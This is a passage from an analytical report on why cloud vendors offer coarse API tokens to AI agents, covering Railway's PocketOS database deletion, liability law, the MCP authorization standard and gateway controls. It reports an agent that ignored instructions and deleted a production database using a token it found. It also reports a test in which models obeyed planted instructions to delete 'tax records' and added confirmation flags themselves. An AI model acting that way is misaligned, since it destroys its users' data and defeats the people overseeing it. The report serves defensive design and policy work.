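| OAuth token | Those the user selects | Those the user selects | No | Only through broad roles |

Crane was therefore right that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular actions, but wrong that they could not be limited to a project or environment. A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted the production database, and the agent's guess would have been correct.

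But Railway overlooked in its reply that PocketOS wanted the token to manage the web addresses of its live services. That would have required a project token for the production environment. Railway lists no way to restrict which actions a project token can perform, so this one could apparently have deleted the production volume too. It would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but not the database it lost. To match the task, the token would have had to be limited to the actions needed for managing web addresses.

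Railway already had something close to such a limit for OAuth tokens. An app can request the role of viewer, member or admin, and its token allows whatever a person with that role could do. In the support thread *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, brezzy1337 complained that a token could create services but not delete them. A Railway employee replied that an OAuth check had blocked the deletion because the token lacked an admin scope, and that personal tokens "bypass that check entirely".

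So Railway's servers could distinguish a deletion from other commands and refuse it, at least for services, but they applied this check only to OAuth tokens. Extending the check to personal tokens might have produced a read-only token, or one that could not delete, for much less work than GitHub needed to divide its API. It would not have produced a token limited to web addresses.

Customers had asked for scoped tokens before the deletion. In *API Token Read Only Access*, mariocodesforfun asked whether the API offered read-only access. The answer was that a token inherits its owner's permissions, so a customer could invite a second user with a lesser role and use that user's token. This is the same kind of workaround as GitHub's bot accounts. Another customer later asked in the same thread for read-only tokens to use with AI agents, and brezzy1337 suggested letting customers list the commands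 a token may send. These threads support Crane's claim that customers wanted scoped tokens, but each involved only a handful of people, so Railway could reasonably have concluded that few customers cared.

### What Railway changed

Railway first made deletions through the API reversible. By 28 April, when Abdelwahab's post appeared, the command the agent had used no longer destroyed a volume immediately. Railway now keeps the volume for 48 hours so the customer can restore it, and also delays deleting the backups. Railway described the change in *Changelog #0288*, published on 1 May, writing that one command "shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database".

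| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Grace period before Railway deletes a project |
| August 2025 | Customers can restore deleted volumes |
| 3 April 2026 | Guardrails, which let administrators forbid certain actions |
| 17 April 2026 | Remote server for connecting AI agents |
| 24 April 2026 | **An agent deletes PocketOS's database** |
| Late April 2026 | 48-hour undo for volumes deleted through the API |
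| 15 May 2026 | Recovery of PostgreSQL databases to an earlier moment |
| August 2026 | Access groups, for customers on committed-spend plans |
| November 2026 | Administrators can see and revoke every workspace token |

Most of the earlier dates come from Railway's list of releases. They show that several of the protections Railway promoted after the incident predated it. Cooper, for instance, pointed to Guardrails. But Abdelwahab listed only two Guardrails policies in operation, and both stop staff from exposing services to the internet; neither concerned deletion.

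Railway had also launched its remote server for AI agents a week before PocketOS lost its data. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. De Arkland of Railway explained that when users connect an agent this way through OAuth, they choose on a consent screen which workspaces and projects it may reach, and they can revoke that access at any time. The agent also gets a fixed list of tools instead of the whole API. Abdelwahab wrote that this made it impossible for an agent "to go rogue".

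That claim was too strong. The server's tools now include one that deletes a database's backups and another that passes plain-English requests to Railway's own agent. Railway marks destructive tools so that the user's software can ask for confirmation, but this works only if the software acts on the mark.

Railway has also changed its default connection in a way that weakens consent by project. In December 2026, its instructions recommended connecting through its command-line program, which reuses the user's own login. This saves a second sign-in, but users can choose which projects to share only when they connect through OAuth. After the incident, Abdelwahab had blamed "the path of least resistance" for PocketOS's overly powerful token, and the easiest way to connect an agent again gives it more access than it may need. It avoids one of PocketOS's mistakes, though, because the editor's settings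 no longer contain a long-lived token. The server doesn't accept project tokens, because Railway wants to know which user is responsible for each action.

In August 2026 Railway introduced access groups. Railway's *Changelog #0303* explains that administrators can give a group of people a role and attach the group to any set of projects. The limits apply wherever a person signs in, including through the API and the MCP server, so an agent that uses an employee's login can see only that employee's projects. According to Railway's *Access groups*, the feature is available only on eligible committed-spend plans, in which customers promise Railway a certain amount of business. This excludes small firms without such a plan, much as other vendors sell access controls mainly to large customers.

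Access groups also don't restrict workspace tokens, which still reach every project in the workspace. Railway advises customers to treat such a token like administrator access. Until November, only the person who created a workspace token could see or revoke it. Railway then let the workspace's administrators do both and began recording token creation in the audit log (*Changelog #0315*, 2026), which would help a company find a forgotten token before an agent does.

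None of these changes restricts which actions a token can perform. In August dimau, a customer worried about agents deleting production data, asked for a read-only token in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*. The person who answered said Railway had none and suggested the MCP server and written instructions telling the agent to ask permission first, although PocketOS's agent had ignored instructions of that kind. Railway's documentation still listed the same token types on 5 December 2026. *Changelog #0319* (2026), which Railway published the day before, announced better monitoring and a larger free plan but no new tokens.

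### Why undo came before finer permissions

Adding undo took much less work than limiting tokens by action would. Replying to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, Railway explained that deletions made in the dashboard already went through a grace period, but the API command had skipped it. Railway only had to send that command through the existing process. To offer tokens limited by action, it would have to assign a permission to every command, as GitHub did. Railway's public API also runs the dashboard, so this would mean classifying nearly everything a customer can do on Railway.

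Undo also requires no action from customers. It protected every Railway volume from the day of its release, including those of customers who had never heard of PocketOS and still had old tokens stored in files. Finer tokens protect only customers who create them and replace the broad ones, and Amazon's experience suggests that many would not do so.

Undo also kept existing scripts working, because a script that deletes a volume gets the same response as before. Abdelwahab wrote that customers' automated programs had always relied on the API to carry out a command as soon as it had checked the token. Crane had asked Railway to require confirmation, by making the user type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. An agent can type the name itself, so only approval by text or email would have been reliable. But that would have stopped every unattended script that deletes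 volumes until somebody answered the message.

Undo did well on the vendor's test because it cost little to develop, added few support calls and drove no developers away. Support calls may even have fallen, since a customer can now restore a volume without contacting the chief executive.

Undo may also make finer tokens less worth building. In the invented example from the start, finer tokens are no longer worth their cost once losses fall by more than a fifth. If undo alone reduced losses by that much, a vendor that built only undo would be making the right decision for society as well as for itself. How far this applies to Railway depends on how much of the damage from misused tokens comes from deletions, and nobody appears to have measured that share.

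Undo has limits even for deletions. Someone has to notice within 48 hours, so a volume deleted on a Friday evening is gone by Sunday evening. The customer's service also stops until somebody restores the volume. An agent with the database's password can delete records without deleting the volume, and the undo for volumes doesn't cover those deletions. Railway's recovery feature for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, does cover them for customers who have switched it on.

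Cost does not fully explain why Railway still lacks finer tokens. It had a working role check for OAuth, and it released new features almost every week after the incident, including a phone app. Other vendors with similar customers do offer finer tokens. Supabase, which also hosts databases, released scoped tokens on 6 October 2026, according to Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026). Customers can limit a token to chosen projects and give it read-only or read-write access to each area, such as databases or file storage. During testing, the tokens did not work with Supabase's MCP server, so anyone connecting an agent still needed a full-access token. The released version checks the token's permissions each time an agent uses a tool.

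Ngrok, whose software connects private systems to the internet, followed in November with fine-grained tokens for its API and MCP server (Ren, 2026, *Introducing fine-grained access tokens for ngrok*). Both companies specifically covered MCP, which suggests that agents influenced their plans. Two examples don't show how common such tokens have become, but they make it harder to argue that a company like Railway couldn't build them.

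### A theft that undo could not reverse

Six months after the PocketOS incident, an attacker broke into Railway itself. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the attack began on 20 October in the servers that turn customers' code into running programs. The attacker exploited an unknown flaw to read files on one of these servers and found a credential there.

Railway had intended the credential only for finishing builds, but an internal task scheduler accepted it as a trusted client. The attacker used the scheduler to read the records of other builds, some of which contained customers' secrets. The credential also gave access to a copy of Railway's source code, which helped the attacker find further weaknesses. Before Railway's engineers shut the attacker out the next day, the attacker had decrypted stored settings from as many as 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85%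 of the total. Railway believes the attacker aimed to collect and resell keys for AI services.

A customer can restore a deleted volume, but the only remedy for exposed secrets is to replace them all and hope that the thief has not used them yet. Narrow permissions, set in advance, limit what a thief can do with a stolen secret. For example, Railway had stored GitHub tokens in the build records that each gave read-only access to a single repository. A thief could have used one to copy that project's code, but not to alter it or reach the customer's other projects. Cooper and colleagues found no sign that the attacker downloaded customers' repositories.

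Giving Railway's customers tokens with narrower permissions would not have prevented this attack, which went through Railway's internal systems. But the attack created an unusual opportunity to introduce them. Railway cancelled every user session and token on 21 October, so customers' scripts had already stopped and needed new tokens anyway. Railway restored service with the same types of token as before.

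### What the contracts and American law provide

The April outage mostly hurt PocketOS and its customers. Railway lost some engineers' time and got a lot of bad publicity, with Crane's post reaching 6.8 million views within days. Railway did not obviously lose Crane's business. After the recovery, he wrote that he had always loved its service, and he began working with the company on improvements.

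Crane said during the outage that he had contacted lawyers, but a claim against Railway would have been difficult. According to the company's summary, Railway's *Terms of Service* make customers responsible for the security of their credentials, restrict Railway's warranties and cap the damages it pays. Customers must also take disputes to arbitration, give up the right to join a class action, and defend Railway against certain third-party claims. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* is more balanced. It includes uptime commitments, and each side agrees to cover certain claims against the other, but it also caps damages.

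Vendors of online services often cap their liability at the fees a customer paid over the previous twelve months. For a customer paying $200 a month, the cap would be $2,400, about 1% of the $200,000 loss in the earlier invented example. The vendor in that example would build tokens with finer permissions only if it had to pay a little over half of the loss.

American courts generally enforce these caps in contracts between businesses, with exceptions that vary by state and mostly concern serious misconduct. In California, a contract cannot limit a company's liability for harm it causes wilfully, but the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that businesses may agree to limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. Suing for negligence instead seldom helps, because the economic loss rule usually prevents a company from recovering purely financial losses that way from a firm it has a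 contract with.

Delta Air Lines is testing in court how broad the exceptions are. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and Delta put its losses at more than $500m. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited any liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, and proving that claim could free Delta from the limit. Delta could afford such a case, but a small software firm would probably spend more on lawyers than it could hope to recover.

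PocketOS would also have had to show that Railway was at fault. PocketOS's staff had left a powerful token where an agent they had chosen could find it. Railway could reply that its server did what a valid token allowed, and Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" in his statement to ABC News. Crane's best arguments were that Railway gave no warning about the token's power and offered an undo in the dashboard but not in the API. He also blamed Cursor, so a court might have had to divide responsibility among several companies.

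No federal law makes a vendor liable for offering coarse permissions. In 2023 the Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* called for a law to stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. Congress did not pass one before that administration left office.

### Insurance

A business can insure against some of this. Ordinary liability insurance is of little use, because the standard American policy does not count electronic data as tangible property. Cyber insurance often pays for restoring data and for income lost during an outage. But insurers designed much of this cover for attacks, and an agent using a valid token on its owner's behalf is not an attacker, so the customer may need an extension for human error or system failure. Even then, cover for lost income usually starts after a waiting period, commonly eight to twelve hours. PocketOS's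 two-day outage was longer than that, but the 48-hour undo should make most future outages of this kind much shorter.

Some insurers are also withdrawing cover for AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. If similar exclusions spread to cyber insurance, businesses that use agents would pay for more of these losses themselves.

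Insurers could instead encourage finer permissions by charging less to customers who use them. Many already require two-factor authentication, and that requirement has probably done more than expert advice to spread it among small firms. The same approach would work for narrow tokens only where vendors offer them. A Railway customer whose insurer demanded read-only tokens for agents would have to move to another host.

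### Two European laws

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if the injured person can't prove negligence. Software counts as a product, and according to the directive's introductory text, this includes software supplied through the cloud or as an online service. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to limit their liability to an injured person, so a cap like Railway's would have no effect on such claims.

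The directive would still not have helped PocketOS, because only natural persons can claim under it, not companies. It does treat the destruction of data as damage, but excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately. This exclusion was meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. The rental firms' customers would have had no claim either, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses such as a lost booking.

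A person whose family photographs vanished from an online storage service could claim compensation if a court found the service defective. The directive therefore gives vendors of consumer software a new reason to guard against accidental deletions, and an undo is probably the easiest way. It does little to make vendors of business software bear their customers' losses. Member states also have to write the directive into national law, and courts may have to decide which versions of continually updated online services reached the market after the deadline.

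The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, regulates how manufacturers design and maintain products that contain software. Most of its obligations apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents since 11 September 2026. Products must have secure default settings and suitable controls against unauthorised access. Both requirements are relevant to tokens, but the act doesn't explicitly require that customers be able to limit a token by action.

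Hosted services mostly fall outside the act. It covers a manufacturer's online processing only if a product the manufacturer sells needs that processing to perform one of its functions. A company that offers only a website is not covered, while the maker of a smart lock must also secure the servers behind the lock's app. Railway is a borderline case. Customers download its command-line program, which would be nearly useless without Railway's API, so a regulator could argue that the act covers both. Railway could answer that it sells hosting and that the program is just one way to use it.

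A separate EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, requires medium-sized and large cloud providers to manage risks to their own systems, including through access control. This requirement is relevant to the October attack. Like the American government's purchasing rules, the directive concerns the provider's security more than the permissions customers can set.

Authorities can fine a company up to €15m or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the main security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. If a regulator decided that a single all-powerful token was an insecure default, the fine could exceed the cost of building finer permissions. But the fine would go to the state, and a business in PocketOS's position would still have to recover its losses under its contract.

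## The Model Context Protocol: what an agent standard leaves to vendors

MCP standardises how an agent finds and calls tools and how it gets an access token, but each vendor decides how fine-grained its permissions are. Railway, for example, decided which tools its MCP server would offer and how far customers could limit an agent's access.

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in spring 2025. By July 2026, MCP's software kits had more than 400 million downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Automated systems account for many such downloads, so the number of developers using the kits is far smaller.

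### Finding and calling a tool

The user works in a host, such as a chat application or code editor, which runs the AI model. The host connects to one or more MCP servers, each of which gives the agent access to a service. A server may run on the user's computer or on the vendor's.

Suppose the retailer's cloud vendor offers an MCP server for logs. The host sends the command `tools/list`, and the server replies with a description of each tool, like this invented one:

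```json
{
  "name": "search_logs",
  "description": "Search the logs of one service",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "service": { "type": "string" },
      "text": { "type": "string" }
    }
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The host passes these descriptions to the model. If the user asks why the checkout page keeps failing, the model may choose this tool and fill in the two values. The host then sends the server this command:

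```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_logs",
    "arguments": { "service": "checkout", "text": "timeout" }
  }
}
```

The server runs the search, usually by calling the vendor's ordinary API, and returns the results for the model to read. The model can then call another tool.

A server that offers only a few tools already limits what an agent can do through it. If it has no tool for deleting logs, the agent can't use it to delete them. The agent may still have other access, as PocketOS's agent did when it found a token in a file.

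### From no authorization to OAuth

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | First version, with no rules on authorization |
| March 2025 | Optional use of OAuth, and labels for read-only and destructive tools |
| June 2025 | Tokens tied to one server |
| November 2025 | Requests for more scope during a task |
| July 2026 | Stricter checks on which authorization server approved a request |

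The first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), left authentication and authorization out of the core standard and invited suggestions for adding them. The omission was understandable because early servers mostly ran on the user's own computer.

The March 2025 version introduced OAuth (Model Context Protocol, 2025), which is still optional. A server on the user's computer is supposed to take its credentials from its environment instead, which often means a key the user has pasted into a settings file.

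Since June 2025, the host has had to name the server it wants a token for (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The server must refuse any token issued for a different server. Without this rule, a malicious server could collect a token meant for the retailer's payroll system and use it there. The rule limits where a token works but doesn't restrict what the token allows there. It wouldn't have stopped the Drift thieves, because they used Salesforce tokens to access Salesforce.

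In November 2025 the maintainers added a way for an agent to request scopes as it needs them (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). The July 2026 version mostly tightened existing checks. The maintainers expect to publish the next version on 30 March 2027, according to their roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Asking for more scope during a task

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses a file service as its example. Suppose a user asks an agent to read some reports and save a summary:

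1. The host contacts the file server without a token. The server refuses the request and names the scope it requires, `files:read`.
2. The host sends the user to the authorization server with a request for that scope. The user approves, and the host receives a token.
3. The agent reads the reports and tries to save its summary. The token doesn't cover writing, so the server refuses again.
4. The host adds the missing scope to the one it already has and asks the user to approve both.
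5. With the user's approval, the host gets a new token and repeats the command.

The refusal in the third step looks roughly like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="files:write",
  error_description="Saving a file needs write access"
```

Users are more likely to understand a request for write access when the agent is about to save something than when they first connect it. The error also names the missing permission. Administrators in Shen and colleagues' experiment made far fewer insecure fixes when they had this kind of detail. MCP recommends that servers name the scope, which is only optional in OAuth.

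But the agent's access only grows. The host asks for the old scopes along with the new one so that the agent keeps access it needs elsewhere, and no step removes write access after the agent has saved the summary. An agent that does many different jobs could eventually hold every scope the vendor offers.

The first request can be too broad as well. If the server's refusal doesn't name a scope, the host asks for all the scopes the server publishes. Under the specification, that list is meant to cover only basic functions, but if a vendor publishes every scope it has, the host will request them all.

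The procedure also needs somebody to approve the request, so an agent working overnight, when nobody is available, has to stop or do without the scope. The maintainers recognise the problem in their roadmap, which describes MCP authorization as assuming "a person with a browser at consent time".

Software that uses MCP has been slow to support these requests. WunderGraph, which sells software for managing APIs, gave each tool its own scope and tested the result with a sample program from MCP's official TypeScript kit. It wrote in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* that it had assumed the problem was solved, "but it isn't yet". A Cursor user reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the code editor displayed the error but gave no way to approve more access without logging out. Another developer complained in *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP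 Spec* that OpenAI's instructions for app makers differed from the standard. These are individual reports, and the companies may have fixed the problems since. But if a host can't request more scope later, the vendor has a reason to request everything at the start.

### Scopes without shared meanings

MCP does not define scopes, so the names `files:read` and `files:write` are only examples. At one vendor, `files:write` might let an agent change files in a single folder, while at another it might also let the agent delete every file in the account. A company that connects an agent to ten services has to learn ten sets of scopes, as it would without MCP.

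Health care's SMART standard does define its scopes, but it covers only medical records. MCP connects agents to payroll programs, code repositories and design tools, which have few actions in common. MCP's maintainers could still have required every server to offer a read-only scope, since nearly every product has some data to read. Instead, they let servers label their tools.

### Labels for dangerous tools

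A server can attach four labels to a tool, showing whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. A tool with no labels counts as potentially destructive. The maintainers' March 2026 article on the labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes them all as hints.

Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create MCP, asked during the original debate how a host could use a label it couldn't trust. A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files. As a compromise, the maintainers decided that hosts should treat labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. An accurate label can prompt a host to ask the user before a deletion, but it doesn't limit the tool, whose token still allows the deletion.

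Most hosts don't use the destructive label even for that purpose. Yao, Yang and colleagues examined the code of 41 open-source hosts and kits for building agents in *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026). In 39 of them, the label made no difference to an ordinary tool call under the default settings. A few of these required approval for every call, but most never required it.

The server can also request confirmation from the user through the host. Yao and colleagues used AI models to classify a sample of tools from 1,000 projects in MCP's official registry. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, with a margin of error from 82% to 95%. Two people checked 60 of the classifications, and their labels for the type of confirmation matched the models' in 58.

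Developers of hosts and servers often rely on each other to ask the user for approval. The maker of one server for mapping software turned off its confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Yao and colleagues paired the sampled tools with 25 open-source applications and found that a destructive command would run without anyone's approval in 60.7% of combinations. The figure falls to 47.5% when they include seven closed-source products, such as Claude Code and Cursor, so the best-known applications are safer than the open-source average.

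In another test, the researchers asked agents to list some notes and delete one called "old draft". They had planted an instruction in the list to also delete "tax records 2025". Four inexpensive models deleted the tax records in 479 of 960 runs, while a fifth model never did. Some servers required the delete command to include `confirm=true`, but the models often added it themselves. Stronger models may be less likely to follow planted instructions.

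Hosts could close most of the gap by asking users to approve every tool that a server hasn't labelled as safe. In the open-source applications, the share of destructive combinations without approval would then fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But among tools that only looked dangerous, the share that triggered an approval request would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Users who get that many requests would probably start approving them without reading them. If the vendor offered a token that couldn't delete anything, the host would need to request approval much less often.

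Labels on individual tools also don't cover the risks of combining tools. The programmer Simon Willison warns about agents that can read private data, read text from strangers and send messages out. An attacker could email such an agent and tell it to send back the private data, even if each tool is harmless alone. A vendor can offer fine-grained permissions for its own product and still not know which other servers the agent uses.

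### Two routes into a GitHub account

GitHub's own MCP server can give an agent less access than GitHub's ordinary API gives a script. Its read-only mode offers only tools that read. GitHub's classic tokens, by contrast, can't grant permission to read private code without also granting permission to change it. About 17% of the server's users turn on read-only mode, according to the maintainers' article. This is low for a setting that takes little effort to turn on, though many people want their agents to write code.

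The mode restricts the server but leaves the token's permissions unchanged. If a user has supplied a classic token, an agent that finds it in a settings file can bypass the server and send GitHub any command the token allows.

The sample GitHub server released with MCP in 2024 gave much less protection. Users could paste in a classic token, which the server sent to GitHub's API with every command, even one that only read a bug report. According to the security firm Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), nearly all the first sample servers relied on broad credentials that never expired. The official examples were later corrected, but thousands of developers had already copied the pattern.

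The current specification forbids servers from passing on tokens issued for another service. That rule doesn't prevent this case, because it applies to tokens that a host sends over the internet, not to a key that a local server reads from its own settings.

Vendors' own servers have had the same weakness, as Supabase's did until October 2026.

### What surveys of real servers found

| Study | Sample | OAuth | Static key or token | No login |
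|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer, October 2025 | Descriptions of 5,205 projects on GitHub | 8.5% | 53% | Unclear |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live servers on the internet | 30.5% | 29.0% | 40.6% |
| *Exposed by Design*, August 2026 | 414 live servers on the internet | 8.2% | Not separated | Not separated |

The studies looked at different things, so these figures don't show a trend. Skverer had a language model read projects' README files, the introductions that developers write for users. The model could not identify the credential type in about a quarter of cases. Many of these projects run on the user's own computer, where MCP doesn't recommend OAuth. Astrix also sells a product for managing agents' credentials.

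Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used search engines that catalogue internet-connected machines to find possible MCP servers. They tried to start an MCP connection with each one and kept those that answered correctly. A manual check of 100 found one mistake. Most of the servers they examined that had no login looked like tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. Their method misses servers inside company networks, which may be better protected or just harder for outsiders to reach.

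*Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of the 414 servers it audited lacked OAuth. In a larger group of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools that could run commands on the server's machine without a login. Anyone who found one could take control of the machine without stealing a token.

A server that uses OAuth can still have an insecure login. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in each. They could only test servers that let any new host register automatically, and 96.6% of these had flaws in that registration, so servers with stricter rules may do better.

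No survey appears to have measured how finely MCP servers divide access. Skverer tried to separate sensitive tools from harmless ones but found too little information in the README files. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from whether vendors label their tools as read-only. A vendor that has labelled each tool as read-only or not has already done part of the work of offering a read-only scope.

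By that measure, a minority of servers are ready. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 194 servers with tools, of which 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected descriptions of 98,291 tools from the official registry's reachable servers. Of these tools, 74% had at least one label, but one publisher had produced 45% of the tools and filled in all four labels on every one. Without that publisher, 52.8% of tools had at least one label. Neither study tested whether the labels were accurate.

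### Company-managed access

Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension that became stable in June 2026, lets employers control which agents connect to which services. It is the furthest-developed related standard. An employee signs in once to the company's identity provider, the service that handles its logins. The provider checks the company's rules and gives the employee's AI application a signed statement, which the application exchanges for a token at each approved service. The employee sees no consent screens (Model Context Protocol).

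Okta leads the underlying protocol, Cross App Access, and was the only identity provider at launch (Okta, 2026). Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code supported it, as did seven services, including Figma and Linear. Anthropic has since listed ten services. Support can be partial. Atlassian, for example, describes its support as a private beta.

A company can use this extension to stop employees from connecting unknown AI tools, as one Vercel employee did. It can allow only its designers to connect Claude to Figma, but it can't let Claude read one design and not another unless Figma offers that permission. Atlassian, for example, still issues tokens with its own scopes after checking the company's statement. Removing the consent screen also means that employees can no longer approve less than the company allows.

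### Internet standards and NIST

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth, is working on the format of that signed statement. MCP's maintainers plan to use it and other IETF work to give agents their own identities. One aim is to let an agent pass on only some of its access when it hands part of a job to another agent. The maintainers also plan to finish support for DPoP, which makes a copied token useless without a secret key. Okta recommended this method after the Drift theft.

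Individuals can also submit drafts to the IETF without its endorsement. *OAuth 2.0 step-up authorization challenge proto* (Lombardo, Babeanu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way for a server to tell a program what further authorization it needs. The draft came from people at Amazon's cloud division, Raiffeisen Bank International and two identity companies. This version expired on 1 January 2026.

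In the United States, NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026. Its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how organizations could identify agents and control their access, and asked for comments. The paper proposed a demonstration project based on existing standards, including OAuth and MCP. Such a project can show vendors and buyers what works, as NIST's early prototypes did for role-based access control, but it doesn't require vendors to offer narrower tokens.

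### Spending limits for agents

Payment companies have gone further in agreeing on what an agent's permission should contain. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. It uses mandates, digitally signed records of what a customer has authorised. Customers can sign for a particular basket at a particular price when they are present, or sign instructions in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price, for purchases made in their absence. At launch, Google released a specification and sample code rather than a service for shoppers.

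OpenAI and Stripe launched a rival protocol the same month, and ChatGPT immediately began using it for some purchases. Stripe's payment tokens can limit an agent to one seller, a maximum amount and a set period. A thief who copied such a token could do little with it, as with a British bank payment consent.

Payments are easier to limit than most actions in business software because every purchase has an amount and a seller. When a customer disputes a card payment, the bank or the seller often bears the loss, so the *L* in the vendor's test is also larger than it was for Railway.

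### A chance to divide access afresh

Vendors want agents to use their products. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other programs, told the protocol's maintainers that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A vendor without an MCP server may lose customers to a rival that has one, so vendors have a reason to build a good interface for agents. Large companies may also refuse to connect agents unless they can limit what the agents can do.

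The new interface is also easier to divide than an old API. GitHub had to assign permissions to hundreds of endpoints, whereas the median server in Trofimov and Novikov's census had 11 tools. A vendor could give each tool its own scope, or sort the tools into a few groups, in days rather than years. Few old scripts depend on the new interface, so changing it would break little. Unlike a script, an agent can often adapt when a vendor splits one tool into two, because it reads the list of tools afresh.

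Supabase and ngrok have released tokens with finer permissions that cover their MCP servers. Supabase also plans to ask the user before its tools run a query that would delete data. The July 2026 version of MCP made this easier for servers like Supabase's.

Limiting access by object remains as hard as before. A scope for the tool `read_file` covers every file unless the vendor also checks which file the agent may open, so eleven tools can still give an agent access to millions of records. The vendor has to make that check in its main product or in new code that duplicates the product's rules.

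The rush to release MCP servers discourages careful design. One unofficial directory listed 714 servers in January 2025 and 16,098 in July, according to Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*. The maintainers report that developers connecting to MCP spend most of their time on authorization. Developers who want to finish quickly can skip it and ask users for a key.

Many of these developers don't work for the vendor whose data they connect to, so they can't create finer permissions. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that some services don't support OAuth, which forces outside developers to ask for long-lived keys. An outside developer can offer fewer tools, but the key still grants every permission the vendor attached to it. Therefore, it is mainly vendors that build their own servers who can redesign permissions.

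### Charging or excluding other companies' agents

Vendors increasingly sell their own agents, which gives them a reason to keep competitors' agents out. In May 2025 Slack, which Salesforce owns, sharply limited how fast many outside apps could read messages and banned them from copying data in bulk. Slack said the change was meant to protect customers' data, and it did reduce what a thief could take from an outside app. It also hurt companies whose search tools and agents rely on customers' Slack messages and compete with Salesforce's products. Slack has since begun supporting company-managed MCP access, which lets it admit outside agents on terms it can control.

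In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser can shop in a customer's Amazon account, arguing that the agent entered without permission and disguised itself as a person. Perplexity replied that customers should be free to choose their own assistant. Amazon has its own shopping assistant and earns advertising revenue when people browse its pages, which an agent does not look at in the same way.

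MCP could make it easier to charge for such access. Since July 2026, each command has carried the name of the AI application and, in a separate header, the name of the tool. The maintainers note that a vendor can use these headers to meter requests. A vendor could let agents read for free and charge for each change, or charge one company's agent more than another's. An application can give a false name, so a vendor that wanted to charge companies different prices would also have to verify who was calling.

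Charging for agent requests could pay for finer permissions. The vendor would keep a larger share of their benefit, and it would need to distinguish reading from writing to set its prices. But it would build those controls to manage agents itself, rather than to let customers manage them. Slack's limits apply to every customer, including a company willing to let a search tool read all its messages. A customer who wants to limit an agent to one channel needs a separate permission, and a vendor that would rather sell its own agent has less reason to make a competitor's agent safe to use.

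## Limits set outside the vendor's software

A customer whose vendor offers only a broad token can still restrict an agent by putting a control between the agent and the vendor's API. Agent makers can also build such controls into their products. If these controls are cheap and effective, vendors have little reason to offer finer permissions, and society loses little when they don't.

A gateway is a separate program that holds the vendor's token and forwards only the commands the customer allows. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. A policy engine checks each tool call against written rules, and can run in a gateway or in the software that runs the agent. The simplest control is to have that software ask the user before the agent acts.

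*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tested a strict sandbox built on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The agent ran in a compartment connected only to the functions its task needed. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tasks, such as paying a bill, and plants an attacker's instructions in the data their tools return. When these instructions fooled the model, it tried 2,095 calls to functions outside its compartment, and the kernel refused them all. But the list of necessary functions came from AgentDojo's own solutions to the tasks, which a real customer wouldn't have. A list of functions also doesn't limit how the agent uses each one, so an agent that needs the payment function to pay a bill can also use it to pay an attacker.

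### A gateway for $50 refunds

Suppose the retailer has an AI agent answer complaints and wants it to refund up to $50 per order. The retailer's payment company offers only one kind of token, which can also issue refunds of any size, change the retailer's bank details and delete records. The retailer gives this token to a gateway and gives the agent a single tool, `refund`. The gateway applies this invented rule:

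```python
def allow(call):
    return (
        call.tool == "refund"
        and call.currency == "USD"
        and call.amount_cents > 0
        and refunded_so_far(call.order_id) + call.amount_cents <= 5000
    )
```

The limit is 5,000 because the amounts are in cents. `refunded_so_far` adds up earlier refunds on the same order.

| What the agent tries | Result |
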